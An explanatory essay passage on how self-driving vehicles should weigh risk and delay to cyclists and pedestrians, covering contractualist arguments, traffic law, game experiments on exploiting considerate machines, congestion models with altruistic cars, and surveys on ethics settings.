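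That calculation uses complaints *ex ante*, before anyone knows who will be hurt. Some contractualists assess complaints *ex post*, by the harm that people actually suffer. If a company's buses, each carrying 30 passengers, squeezed past cyclists 10 million times, one cyclist would die on average and the passengers would save about 95 years in total. An ex post contractualist would reject the practice because the cyclist who died would have lost decades of life, while no passenger would have gained more than ten seconds on a trip. But the same argument counts against passing with plenty of room, since that would also kill somebody if buses did it often enough.

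The ex ante view has the opposite weakness. Like the risk ceiling in Geisslinger's planner, it limits the danger of each pass but not the total over many passes. Jussi Suikkanen proposes a version of contractualism that considers both the harms people suffer and the risks they live with. This seems sensible for a bus company, because a cyclist who is never hit may still ride in fear every day.

### Objections to strict limits

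Many philosophers think that the number of people affected must matter at some point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes a case from Parfit in which everyone will die at 30 unless we act. We can let one person live to 70, or let that person and up to a million others live to 35. Comparing complaints one at a time favours giving one person the extra 40 years, which Parfit thought was clearly wrong. One reply, which Alex Voorhoeve defended in "How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?" (2014), is to add up claims only if they are serious enough compared with the strongest competing claim. Saving a million people ten seconds each would then never outweigh a death, but preventing many permanent injuries might.

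A more basic objection is that every trip imposes some risk. Even while waiting behind the cyclist, the bus could have a brake failure. If people had an absolute right against any added risk, nobody could drive. The right could apply only above some probability, but *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, argues that nobody has found a credible way to derive such a threshold, and that a threshold shouldn't ignore the benefits of taking the risk. The ex ante comparison above partly answers this, because its threshold rises with the largest individual benefit. But it still depends on a value for a life and on the idea that money can measure the strength of a complaint.

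A company shouldn't ignore a danger just because it is too small to show up in crash statistics. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives the example of a chemical that raises the rate of lung cancer among 1,000 people from 10% to 10.5%. It causes five extra cases, but researchers couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. As a rule of thumb, he says, studies can reliably detect only a relative rise of about 10% or more in an existing risk. A company's buses could therefore kill several cyclists by squeezing past them before anyone could show that this was the cause.

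Strict limits can also stop a vehicle from doing its job. Suppose the narrow road continues for 10 km, and the bus could pass the cyclist with 1.4 metres of clearance instead of the required 1.5. The journey would take 15 minutes at 40 km/h, but it takes 40 minutes behind a cyclist riding at 15 km/h. Thirty passengers would lose a total of 12.5 hours to give the cyclist an extra 10 centimetres. A constraint and a ranked list both keep the bus behind the cyclist, because neither gives any weight to the 12.5 hours. The problem is worse when stopping is dangerous, as it was for the Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane.

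A designer can reduce this problem by using two thresholds. The bus could be forbidden to pass with less than a metre of room, free to pass with more than 1.5 metres, and required to weigh the delay against the danger in between. It could also slow down to pass, since a slower bus would do less harm if it hit the cyclist. The rule would still change abruptly at one metre, but the difference between the two sides would be less than the whole value of the journey.

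### Agreeing to a practice

People can also accept a practice as a whole, which is another reply to the objection that every trip is risky. Hansson allows others to override a person's right against risk when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits that person. Most cyclists benefit from motor traffic, which brings them food, parcels and sometimes a lift home, so they have good reason to accept buses that pass carefully.

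Whether this justifies squeezing past depends on the figures. Suppose someone uses the narrow road 500 times a year, half of them by bicycle and half by bus, and one bus squeezes past on each ride. The rule saves this person 250 × 10 seconds, worth about $15 a year, but exposes them to 250 added risks of 1 in 10 million, valued at about $342. They would be much better off if the buses waited. They would gain from the rule only if they took at least 23 bus trips for every ride. Squeezing past with a full bus has a net benefit only because passengers far outnumber cyclists, not because the practice benefits everyone.

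Cyclists haven't actually agreed to anything, either. Riding on a public road doesn't mean accepting whatever clearance a bus company chooses, and some people can't afford another way to travel. The argument from a shared practice is strongest when the people who bear the risk also get a reasonable share of the benefit, and when the company has already taken the easy precautions, such as waiting ten seconds.

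### What official rules require

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in 2017. They put the protection of individuals ahead of all other utilitarian considerations, and require a car to accept harm to animals or property if that prevents injury to a person. In an unavoidable crash, they prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age or sex. They also prohibit offsetting victims against one another, although under the rules, programming cars to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. People who help create the risks of traffic are forbidden to sacrifice people who aren't involved.

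The commission considered automated driving acceptable if it caused less harm than human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. But this balance is a total, so a fleet could improve it while making cyclists less safe.

The expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 addressed that gap by recommending that no category of road user should face more risk from automated vehicles than from conventional ones, and that the vehicles should adapt to vulnerable people rather than the reverse. It thought regulators might be unable to specify exactly what a car should do in an unavoidable crash, but that the car's behaviour could still be ethical if it followed from a fair distribution of risk in ordinary driving. Under this approach, the company would have to compare cyclists' risk with and without its buses, and couldn't offset greater danger to cyclists with greater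 safety for passengers.

These reports are advice, but parts of them resemble current law.

- Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires autonomous vehicles to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. If human lives are at risk whatever the vehicle does, it may not weigh them by personal characteristics. A vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law has to bring itself to a safe stop.
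- The EU's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain the same ban on personal characteristics. They also forbid ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.
- UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping, says the system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable.
- The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver.

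None of these provisions states how many seconds of delay justify a small risk. Ordinary traffic law is more definite in the bus example. German drivers must leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere, so a bus that can leave only 1 metre has to wait, whether full or empty. California requires three feet (about 0.9 metres), but if conditions make that impossible, a driver must slow to a safe speed and may pass only when this wouldn't endanger the cyclist. This exception makes a vehicle less likely to be stuck behind a cyclist for miles, but a planner still has to decide what counts as endangering someone.

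### Scoring movements by people's reasons

Some recent researchers have gone back to weighing, but with an explicit place for each person's reasons. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, started from a case in which a Tesla stayed behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking was illegal. They simulated a car behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h, with no oncoming traffic, and gave each possible movement a score:

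score = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

The policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants enough room and no car behind for long. Each person's satisfaction is averaged over the movement and runs from 0 to 1, and the weights w add up to 1. The balance factor B is 1 when the weights are equal and falls to 0 if anyone's weight is 0.

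With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The result partly reflects the formula for the cyclist's satisfaction, which falls by only 18% at any moment when the car is a metre too close. If the cyclist wants 2 metres of room, a car that is touching them still scores 0.67 for safety at that moment. Averaging over the whole movement then dilutes the dangerous seconds with safe ones.

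The balance factor doesn't protect the cyclist either. It depends on the weights and not on the movement, so it multiplies every movement's score by the same number and can't change which movement scores highest. If anyone's weight is zero, every score is zero and the method can't recommend a movement. But a weight of one in a thousand avoids this and still leaves the cyclist with almost no influence.

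Suryana and colleagues don't endorse breaking traffic rules, and they offer the method to evaluate a planner's choices, not to replace the planner. An outside judge could use it to work backwards from a car's choice to the weights that would justify it. If a close pass is the best option only when the driver's time counts for far more than the cyclist's safety, the company should explain that weighting. The evidence so far is a single simulated scenario, and the researchers didn't ask any cyclists or drivers whether the formulas matched their reasons.

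Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024) also want designers to write ethical goals into an explicit formula. Their "augmented utilitarianism" aims to minimise harm while taking account of duties, virtues and the point of view of the people affected. But if a planner simply adds a duty to the other terms, the duty becomes one more heavily weighted term, and benefits to enough passengers can outweigh it. A designer who wants both methods could rule out the movements that leave the cyclist too little room, then use people's reasons to choose among the rest.

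## How people and other machines respond to a considerate vehicle

A hard limit makes a vehicle predictable. This helps everyone nearby, including people who want to go first, because pedestrians who know a car will never drive into them have less reason to wait for it. A weight that gives the best result in one encounter can therefore give a worse one once people adapt to it.

### A crossing game

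Suppose a car and a pedestrian reach a crossing at about the same time. The table gives invented delays, with the car's listed first.

| | Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Car keeps going | crash | 0 s, 1 s |
| Car stops | 4 s, 0 s | 6 s, 3 s |

With equal weights, the best outcome is for the car to keep going and the pedestrian to wait, for a total loss of 1 second. But a pedestrian who is sure that the car will stop for anyone in the road loses a second by waiting and nothing by stepping out. The pedestrian therefore steps out, and the car loses 4 seconds.

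A pedestrian gets to go first because the car is reliably safe, however much weight it gives to costs to others. Even a car that gives those costs a weight of 0 has to brake for a person in front of it if its software forbids hitting people.

Now suppose that in half of all encounters, waiting would delay the pedestrian by 6 seconds instead of 1, perhaps because more cars are coming. In those cases the car should stop, because stopping would delay it by only 4 seconds.

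| Who goes first | Total loss when waiting costs the pedestrian 1 s | Total loss when it costs 6 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever would lose more by waiting | 1 s | 4 s | 2.5 s |
| The car every time | 1 s | 6 s | 3.5 s |
| The pedestrian every time | 4 s | 4 s | 4 s |

Equal weights give the lowest average loss, but only if pedestrians sometimes wait. If pedestrians learn to go first every time, the average loss is higher than if the car had never given way.

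Whether a pedestrian exploits a considerate car by making it yield depends on who had the right to go first. At a marked crosswalk, the law often gives that right to the pedestrian, who is then not exploiting the car by using it. Away from a crosswalk, a pedestrian who delays a passenger by 4 seconds to save 1 is relying on the car to yield so that they can get more than their share.

### Millard-Ball's model of the crosswalk

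*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analysed crossings as a game of *chicken*, in which each party wants the other to give way but the worst outcome is that neither does. According to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*, Millard-Ball compared a version in which the pedestrian gives way to a human driver with one in which the pedestrian crosses ahead of a self-driving car, knowing that the car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law.

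Millard-Ball concluded that pedestrians would be able to act with impunity, and that this disadvantage for automated cars could slow their adoption in cities. In a blog post, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), he imagined Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. He also thought the same change could have the benefit of encouraging neighbourhoods designed around walking.

The result depends on how safe pedestrians think the car is. At the US values used earlier, stepping out to save a second is worthwhile only if the chance of being killed is below about 1 in 2.3 billion. Pedestrians don't calculate this, but one who did would need extraordinary confidence in the car, and a single widely reported death could destroy that confidence. The model's result is deduced from assumptions about what pedestrians want and believe, so it needs to be tested against evidence of how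 people actually behave.

### Laboratory games with cooperative machines

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with almost 2,000 participants. Each participant played one short game for money against either another person or an AI agent. In the main experiments, the agent cooperated as often as people had in the same game.

In the Trust game, for example, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. When the first player was a person, 75% of second players chose the equal split, compared with only 34% when it was an AI agent.

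| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player) | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity (final move) | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Mistrust doesn't explain the gap, since 83% of second players in the Trust game expected the AI agent to cooperate, compared with 79% for a person. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because the gap was not statistically significant in Stag Hunt, where a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than by cooperating. In the Reciprocity game, people who took advantage of an AI agent felt less guilty than those who took advantage of a person.

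The evidence is weaker for Chicken, the game most like a crossing. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. With two-sided tests, the results for Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma would have just missed statistical significance. When the researchers repeated Chicken with different descriptions of the agent, more people cooperated with it, which the researchers attribute partly to people exploiting it less.

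Each participant also played only once, so the experiments show that people are ready to take advantage of a machine, but not what they learn from meeting it every day. No identifiable person lost money when the agent did, whereas a self-driving car often carries a passenger. People might behave better if they could see that passenger.

The behaviour also isn't universal. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants. In the Trust game, 56% of Japanese second players chose the equal split with an AI agent and 66% with a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Japanese players who exploited the agent rated their guilt at an average of 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 in the United States. People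 in Japan might therefore be less likely than Americans to take advantage of a considerate car, although the experiment can't rule out a small amount of exploitation there too.

### Driving games with automatic assistance

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, came closer to real driving. They paired 300 people, each of whom drove a small robot car over the internet along a single road towards their partner's car. To avoid a collision, at least one car had to leave the road, which cut its speed by 75%. Each pair met ten times, and players earned more the sooner they reached the other end.

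Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, and some swerved automatically at the last moment. Half the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!". The table shows the share of all rounds in which players took turns giving way.

| Assistance in both cars | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
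| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The payoffs explain the zeros. Suppose a clear run earns 10 points, leaving the road loses 3, and a crash gives both players 0. Without assistance, a player who expects the other to go straight should swerve, because 7 is better than 0. With automatic steering, both cars swerve at the last moment if neither player does, and each player might get 8. Because the system prevents the crash, going straight earns 8 or 10 while swerving earns 7 whatever the other player does, so players no longer have a reason to give way.

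Players with automatic steering lost the habit of taking turns, but they still earned more than any other group, and more than the pairs in other groups who took turns. The combination of automatic braking and steering is better evidence that losing the habit does harm. Pairs with both systems would have earned most by taking turns, because an automatic swerve delayed players more than an early one, but they rarely did so.

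In a further test with 15 pairs, Shirado and colleagues switched off the automatic steering after five rounds. Players drove much as before and did not give way significantly more often. This suggests that the habit of not giving way can outlast the technology, but five rounds are too few to show for how long. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) later compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. Players were more willing to return a favour with physical cars, but automatic steering reduced that willingness by more than physical cars raised it.

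These experiments are only indirect evidence about self-driving cars, because people drove both cars. But a self-driving car that always avoids the crash affects an oncoming driver much as the automatic steering did, by making it safe to go straight. Automatic braking had a better effect. Without messages, it raised the share of rounds in which one player gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, apparently because slower cars gave people time to see what the other was doing. A self-driving car may therefore get more cooperation by slowing early than by swerving late.

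### Encounters on real streets

In the field study *Ghost Driver* (2016), Dirk Rothenbücher and his colleagues hid a driver inside a car-seat costume so that the car looked empty, then observed 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or a traffic circle. Most handled the encounter smoothly. Encounters went less smoothly when the car moved into the crosswalk just as people were about to step out.

Drivers may be quicker than pedestrians to take advantage of automated cars. In *Behavioral Adaptations of Human Drivers Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (2022), Shubham Soni and his colleagues report a small field test in which drivers pulled out into smaller gaps in front of a car they thought was automated than in front of an ordinary one. They also left the car less room after overtaking it when they thought it was automated. These findings fit the laboratory results, but the researchers staged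 the encounters in both field studies, so neither is strong evidence about what drivers would learn from meeting the same company's cars every day for a year.

If drivers did learn to push in, they could delay other traffic too. LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* quotes Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher who worked on the 2021 games, warning that automated cars would cause traffic jams if nobody let them merge.

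### Altruistic cars at a bottleneck

A considerate car also affects drivers who never encounter it. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* models a *weaving ramp*, a stretch of highway where an exit closely follows an entrance, so vehicles joining and leaving cross paths. Through traffic in the outer lane can stay there among the crossing vehicles or move to the inner lane. Each lane gets slower as more vehicles choose it. Selfish drivers switch lanes until neither is faster, and in the cases the researchers study, this puts too many of them in the inner lane.

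Suppose that 60 of every 100 of these drivers stay in the outer lane when everyone is selfish, but total delay would be lowest if 70 stayed. These figures roughly match the turning points in one of the paper's examples. If 30 of the vehicles become altruistic and all of them stay, only 30 selfish drivers stay and the other 40 still move over. The outer lane still has 60 vehicles, so delay doesn't fall. It starts to fall when more than 60 of the 100 vehicles are altruistic, and reaches its minimum at about 70.

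While delay stays flat, the altruistic cars lose nothing, because both choices are equally slow, though the researchers describe the selfish drivers as exploiting them at this stage. Above 60%, the outer lane becomes slower than the inner one, so the altruistic cars begin to lose time and traffic as a whole starts to benefit.

The model also includes partly altruistic cars, whose social value orientation determines the weight they give to others. These cars reduced total delay, but not to the minimum. In one comparison, when cars and drivers had a mix of orientations, delay began to fall when about 75% of the vehicles were automated, instead of about 65%. It then fell in steps, with flat stretches between them. A city that judged the policy during a flat stretch could wrongly conclude that altruistic cars don't work.

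These percentages shouldn't guide decisions about real roads yet, because the researchers fitted their formulas to a traffic simulator and tested them against the same one. They also say the model suits free-flowing traffic better than queues, which are the main reason people worry about bottlenecks.

### When partial altruism makes congestion worse

In the first version of this model, a central controller predicts how selfish drivers will respond before it routes the altruistic cars. The controller can't make total delay worse, because it could always give those cars the routes selfish drivers would have taken. Altruistic cars that don't account for selfish drivers' response can increase total delay.

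In an invented example, three roads lead into a town and each takes 20 minutes. Self-driving cars come from the north and can use the north or middle road. Human drivers come from the south and can use the middle or south road. At first, only human drivers use the middle road.

| Road | Cars using it | Delay one more car causes each of them | Total delay it causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 200 | 2.4 s | 8 min |
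| Middle | 20 | 15 s | 5 min |
| South | 5,000 | 0.12 s | 10 min |

An altruistic car on the north road can apparently save everyone else 3 minutes in total by switching to the middle road, where it causes 5 minutes of delay instead of 8. But this makes the middle road slightly slower than the south road, so a human driver moves from the middle road to the south road and causes 10 minutes of delay instead of 5. In the end, the north road has one car fewer and the south road has one more, which adds 2 minutes to the total delay. This repeats until no human drivers are left on the middle road. Selfish self-driving cars would have stayed on the north road.

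Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, calculates how bad such effects can get on a broad class of networks under "partial altruism", meaning that some vehicles are completely altruistic and the rest completely selfish. The worst possible harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, and it shrinks to zero as the altruistic share approaches 0% or 100%. It also grows in proportion to how steeply delay rises with traffic. Unless the altruistic share is close to 0% or 100%, this harm can exceed the harm caused when everyone is selfish. Theorists measure the harm from selfishness by the *price of anarchy*, which is the total delay when everyone is selfish divided by the lowest possible total delay.

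These are worst cases, and other kinds of network give better news. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) considers drivers who each choose a single road from the same set, where delay rises in a straight line with traffic. If a share α of them is altruistic, total delay is at most

(4 − 2α) ÷ (3 − α)

times the lowest possible. The limit falls from 1.33 with no altruists to 1.2 when half are altruistic and 1 when all are. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, look for conditions that guarantee an improvement. One of them is that every driver can use every route, which isn't true in the town with three roads.

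The main lesson for designers is that a routing planner should predict how other drivers will reroute in response to its choice, and compare its options by the total delay after they do. A planner that assumes other drivers' routes stay fixed may choose badly, even if it is designed to count the delay it causes them.

### Holding a place some of the time

One remedy for exploitation is for the vehicle to refuse to give way now and then. Suppose a driver who tries to push in front of a self-driving car saves 4 seconds if the car gives way, but loses 6 by braking and dropping back if it doesn't. If the car holds its place in a share h of these attempts, pushing in pays on average when

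4 × (1 − h) > 6 × h

which is true when h is below 0.4. The car would have to hold its place at least 40% of the time to discourage the driver, which is more than "occasional" suggests. It could do this only where it could still stop safely if the driver came in anyway.

The car can be even less assertive with pedestrians, because it must stop for anyone already in the road. It can keep its speed while the pedestrian is on the kerb, as long as it could still stop if they stepped out. That may be enough to keep people from going first out of habit.

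Choosing at random when to be assertive is unfair to people who aren't trying to take advantage of the car. Someone with a walking stick may set off early because they need longer to cross, and a small child may not understand what an approaching car is about to do. A car that refused to give way 40% of the time would refuse them as often as it refused a driver who pushes in every morning.

### Cooperating with those who cooperate

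Another remedy is to treat people as they have treated others. The simplest version is *tit for tat*, a program that cooperates at first and then copies the other party's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). It did better than more complicated rivals in his computer tournaments, partly because the same players met many times.

A strategy that relies on repeated meetings could also work for two companies' robots in one warehouse, but most people who meet on a city street never meet again. People may also respond less well to such a strategy when a machine uses it. According to research that Karpus and colleagues (2021) discuss, algorithms can learn to get people to cooperate in repeated games, but cooperation collapses when people find out their partner is a machine.

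A vehicle could instead rely on what other vehicles had recorded. *Traffic Games* simulates freeway drivers who cooperate on the basis of reputation, but without real data on how many drivers are cooperative. A real system would also have to recognise number plates or faces and keep a record of how considerate each person had been. This would take a lot of surveillance to save a few seconds, and the record would contain mistakes. For example, a vehicle could mistake someone who crosses slowly because of arthritis for someone who dawdles to annoy drivers, since both cause the same delay.

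A better rule would attach the condition to the turn instead of the person. When two lanes merge, the car can let one vehicle in and then go itself. At a crossing without signals, where pedestrians don't have priority by law, it can wait for everyone who is already there and then go before later arrivals who are still on the kerb. A slow walker's turn lasts until they reach the other side. The car needs no record of anyone's past behaviour, and a pushy driver gains at most one place.

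### Credits for giving way

A more formal kind of reciprocity uses credits. In *Today Me, Tomorrow Thee* (2019), Andrea Censi and his colleagues propose giving each participating road user a credit counter called *karma*. When two vehicles want the same slot at an intersection, the one that goes first can give credits to the one that waits. In their calculations, self-interested users did almost as well in total as they would have under a central plan for everyone's benefit.

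Suppose two commuters meet at the same intersection on Monday and Tuesday, and one is late on Monday and the other on Tuesday. A commuter who waits loses 1 point on a normal day and 5 when late. If a coin decides who goes first, each can expect to lose (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 points over the two days. If the late commuter spends credits to go first each day, each loses only 1 point.

This method largely avoids the problem of comparing one person's hurry with another's. Everyone starts with the same number of credits, and each person decides when their time matters most. Richer people can't buy priority, as long as nobody is allowed to sell credits. But people with consistently greater needs are worse off. A home nurse who is always in a hurry between patients would soon run out, while someone with few urgent trips would build up credits they didn't need.

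Children, pedestrians and most cyclists would have no credit account. If a car earned credits for giving way to other cars but not for stopping for a pedestrian, companies would have a reason to favour other cars. The operator could issue new credits to cars that stop for pedestrians, but a pedestrian's priority shouldn't depend on credits. It is simpler to keep people on foot outside the scheme, fix their priority by rule, and use credits only to decide the order among vehicles.

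### Whether people have to earn courtesy

Conditional cooperation and credits both assume that people may receive less consideration if they give less. H. L. A. Hart gave a reason for this in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955), arguing that when people restrict their own freedom under shared rules, those who benefit owe them the same restraint. A driver who pushes in every day relies on other drivers to brake, so has weak grounds for complaint when a car doesn't let them in.

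David Gauthier went further in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), arguing that rational people restrain themselves only towards others who are likely to do the same. Martha Nussbaum objected in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that theories based on mutual advantage leave out people with severe disabilities, who may have little to offer in return. Her objection also applies to traffic. A toddler will never let a car merge, but nobody thinks a car should therefore take less care around the toddler.

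Hart's argument is convincing for small delays between adults who can all take their turn. It doesn't justify putting anyone in more danger, because a car's duty not to injure people doesn't depend on whether they give way to it. When the car can't tell whether someone is unwilling or unable to cooperate, it should assume they are unable. If that assumption is wrong, the result is usually a delay of a few seconds, which is less serious than denying consideration to someone who needs it.

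### Judging an act or a policy

In the crossing game, stopping is the right act once the pedestrian has stepped out, because the alternative is a crash. Yet a policy of always stopping can raise the average loss from 2.5 seconds to 4, because it changes how many people step out. John Rawls drew this distinction between act and policy in "Two Concepts of Rules" (1955), arguing that the reasons for having a practice differ from the reasons for an act within it. J. J. C. Smart, defending utilitarians who judge each act separately, replied that it was "rule worship" to follow a rule when breaking it would do more good.

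The dispute matters less than it seems to for a company that writes driving software. Installing the software is an act, and its consequences include everything people learn from the cars that run it. A utilitarian who judges only acts must therefore count those effects when judging the company's decision. Contractualists reach the same conclusion directly, because their test already applies to rules.

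Judging policies can also justify too much. At the values used earlier, a chance of death just above 1 in 2.3 billion would stop a calculating pedestrian from stepping out to save a second. A company could create that risk by programming its cars not to brake on very rare occasions. If the threat worked, hardly anyone would step out, and the time saved could be worth more than the few expected deaths. A utilitarian could object that real pedestrians don't calculate like this, so the threat would kill people without changing anyone's behaviour. Defenders of rights-based ethics would reject the policy even if it worked, because it would deliberately let a car kill someone to make others wait.

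## Who sets the weights, and how to check them on the road

A company that writes driving software chooses a policy for everyone who encounters its cars, including people who have never ridden in one. The owner, passenger, fleet operator or state could instead set the weight the car gives to other people's costs. People outside the car can't see that weight, whoever sets it, so they need another way to find out how the car behaves toward them.

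### A knob for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, explore letting the passenger choose whose lives the car prioritises in an unavoidable crash. Their imagined control has three settings. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passengers to save others, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode it counts every life equally and minimises deaths. If the passenger isn't in danger, for instance when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one passer-by, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

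Since real crashes are uncertain, they also describe a knob that turns continuously. The passenger's life gets a weight of x and the other person's life gets 1 − x, so

weight on others = (1 − x) ÷ x

Suppose x is 0.6. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing someone else. The weighted risks are 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If going straight had only a 70% chance of killing the other person, its weighted risk would be 0.28 and the car would go straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

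The same setting could govern ordinary driving. In the merge example, the car cuts in whenever the weight on others is below 0.75. At x = 0.6 the weight is 0.67, so the car cuts in. At x = 0.55 the weight is 0.82, so the car takes the larger gap, delaying the other driver by four seconds less.

Extreme settings are harder to accept. At x = 0.95, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain rather than expose its passenger to a 10% chance of death. Contissa and colleagues doubt that this would be legal, and think each legal system would have to limit how selfish the setting could be. If the knob allowed an illegal choice, the manufacturer would be liable along with the passenger. They also expect selfish settings to raise insurance premiums. Those premiums would reflect the danger to others but not small delays, because a driver who lost five seconds would have nothing to claim.

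Their main legal argument is about *necessity*, a defence that can excuse someone who harms another person to escape a present danger. A human driver who stays on course to save their own life may have this defence, but a programmer who is in no danger may not. Letting the passenger choose might make the defence available again. This argument is not very convincing, because a passenger who selects egoistic mode before leaving home isn't escaping a present danger either. Contissa and colleagues themselves question whether the defence would cover a passenger who faced only a 2% risk when the other person was certain to die.

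There is also a moral argument for personal settings. Contissa and colleagues report that Jason Millar argued in 2015 that a machine can act as a person's moral proxy, so designers should leave such choices to the user where they reasonably can. This argument is good when the machine's effects fall on its user, but much weaker when they fall on the driver in the next lane, who also has moral views but can't choose the setting.

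### The case for a single setting

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that everyone should have the same mandatory setting. Contissa and colleagues summarise this argument in three claims: personal settings lead to results society doesn't want, a mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm is in society's considered interest, and cars should sometimes sacrifice their own passengers to save more people.

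Letting owners choose the setting creates a social dilemma. Suppose a selfish setting removes 1 unit of risk from the owner and adds 3 units to other people. If everybody owns a car and chooses this setting, each person gains 1 unit of safety but bears an average of 3 units of risk from other people's cars, so everyone is 2 units worse off. Yet each owner is 1 unit safer with the selfish setting, whatever the others choose, and a mandatory setting removes the temptation to choose it.

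Like Harsanyi's argument for equal weight, this one doesn't hold for everyone. Someone who rarely walks and mostly travels in a heavy car might bear only half a unit of risk from other people's settings, and would do better if everyone chose freely. The rule's defenders therefore also need an argument from fairness.

*No ethics settings for autonomous vehicles* rejects both options, arguing that either one programs a car to choose one human life over another and so causes serious moral damage. It would leave such programming out altogether. Whether or not that is right for crashes, a planner can't avoid setting weights in ordinary driving, because leaving out other people's delay gives it a weight of zero.

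### What people approve of and what they would buy

Mandatory settings may be unpopular with buyers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans, run in 2015 with 182 to 451 participants each. The table gives some of the main results, with likelihoods shown as medians on a 100-point scale.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
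| More moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians | 76% agreed |
| Car should sacrifice its passenger to save one pedestrian | 23% agreed |
| Likelihood of buying a car that protects its passengers | 50 |
| Likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths | 19 |
| Likelihood of buying if the government does not require cars to minimise deaths | 59 |
| Likelihood of buying if the government does require it | 21 |

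For the two purchase questions in the middle of the table, participants imagined riding with a family member. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several algorithms. They gave the algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for their own car.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent 5 more. If the rule delayed adoption by one year, it would take 200 years to prevent as many deaths as the delay had caused.

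Participants were paid 25 cents each to answer hypothetical questions about a product that nobody could buy, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that these early opinions may not last. The surveys were also about situations in which someone was certain to die. A buyer who refuses a car that would kill them may not mind one that waits for a larger gap in traffic and arrives three seconds later, so the results are weak evidence against regulating ordinary driving.

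*The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Martin, Kusev and colleagues, 2017) criticised the surveys for describing the crash only from the passenger's side, since people who buy cars are also pedestrians. A later paper by Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether this mattered. Participants divided £50,000 between a car that would swerve and kill its passenger and one that would stay on course and kill ten pedestrians. Those who imagined themselves as the passenger assigned about £10,000 less to the car that swerved. Those who read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians assigned it about £30,000 more. A repeat with 300 new participants gave similar results.

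The researchers describe the second version as giving participants even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, but the scenario didn't state any odds. A reader could reasonably think they had ten chances in eleven of being a pedestrian, in which case the car that swerved was also the safer choice for them. Real buyers, by contrast, know that they will be the passenger in their own car, and that buying a considerate one does nothing to protect them from other people's cars. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people would accept a rule for all cars than that they would choose considerate cars individually, which supports Gogoll and Müller's position.

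Other researchers have found that the conflict persists. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports that people who took the pedestrian's perspective were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least willing. Both groups became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose, but the difference between them never fully disappeared.

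*Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) asked 460 people in China whether they would design or buy cars with various algorithms. For a utilitarian car, 56% would design it and 44% would buy it, a smaller gap than the American scores might suggest. For an egoistic car, the figures were 39% and 42%. The most popular option was a hybrid that protects the passenger whenever the passenger is at risk and otherwise saves the greater number. For this car, 84% would design it and 77% would buy it.

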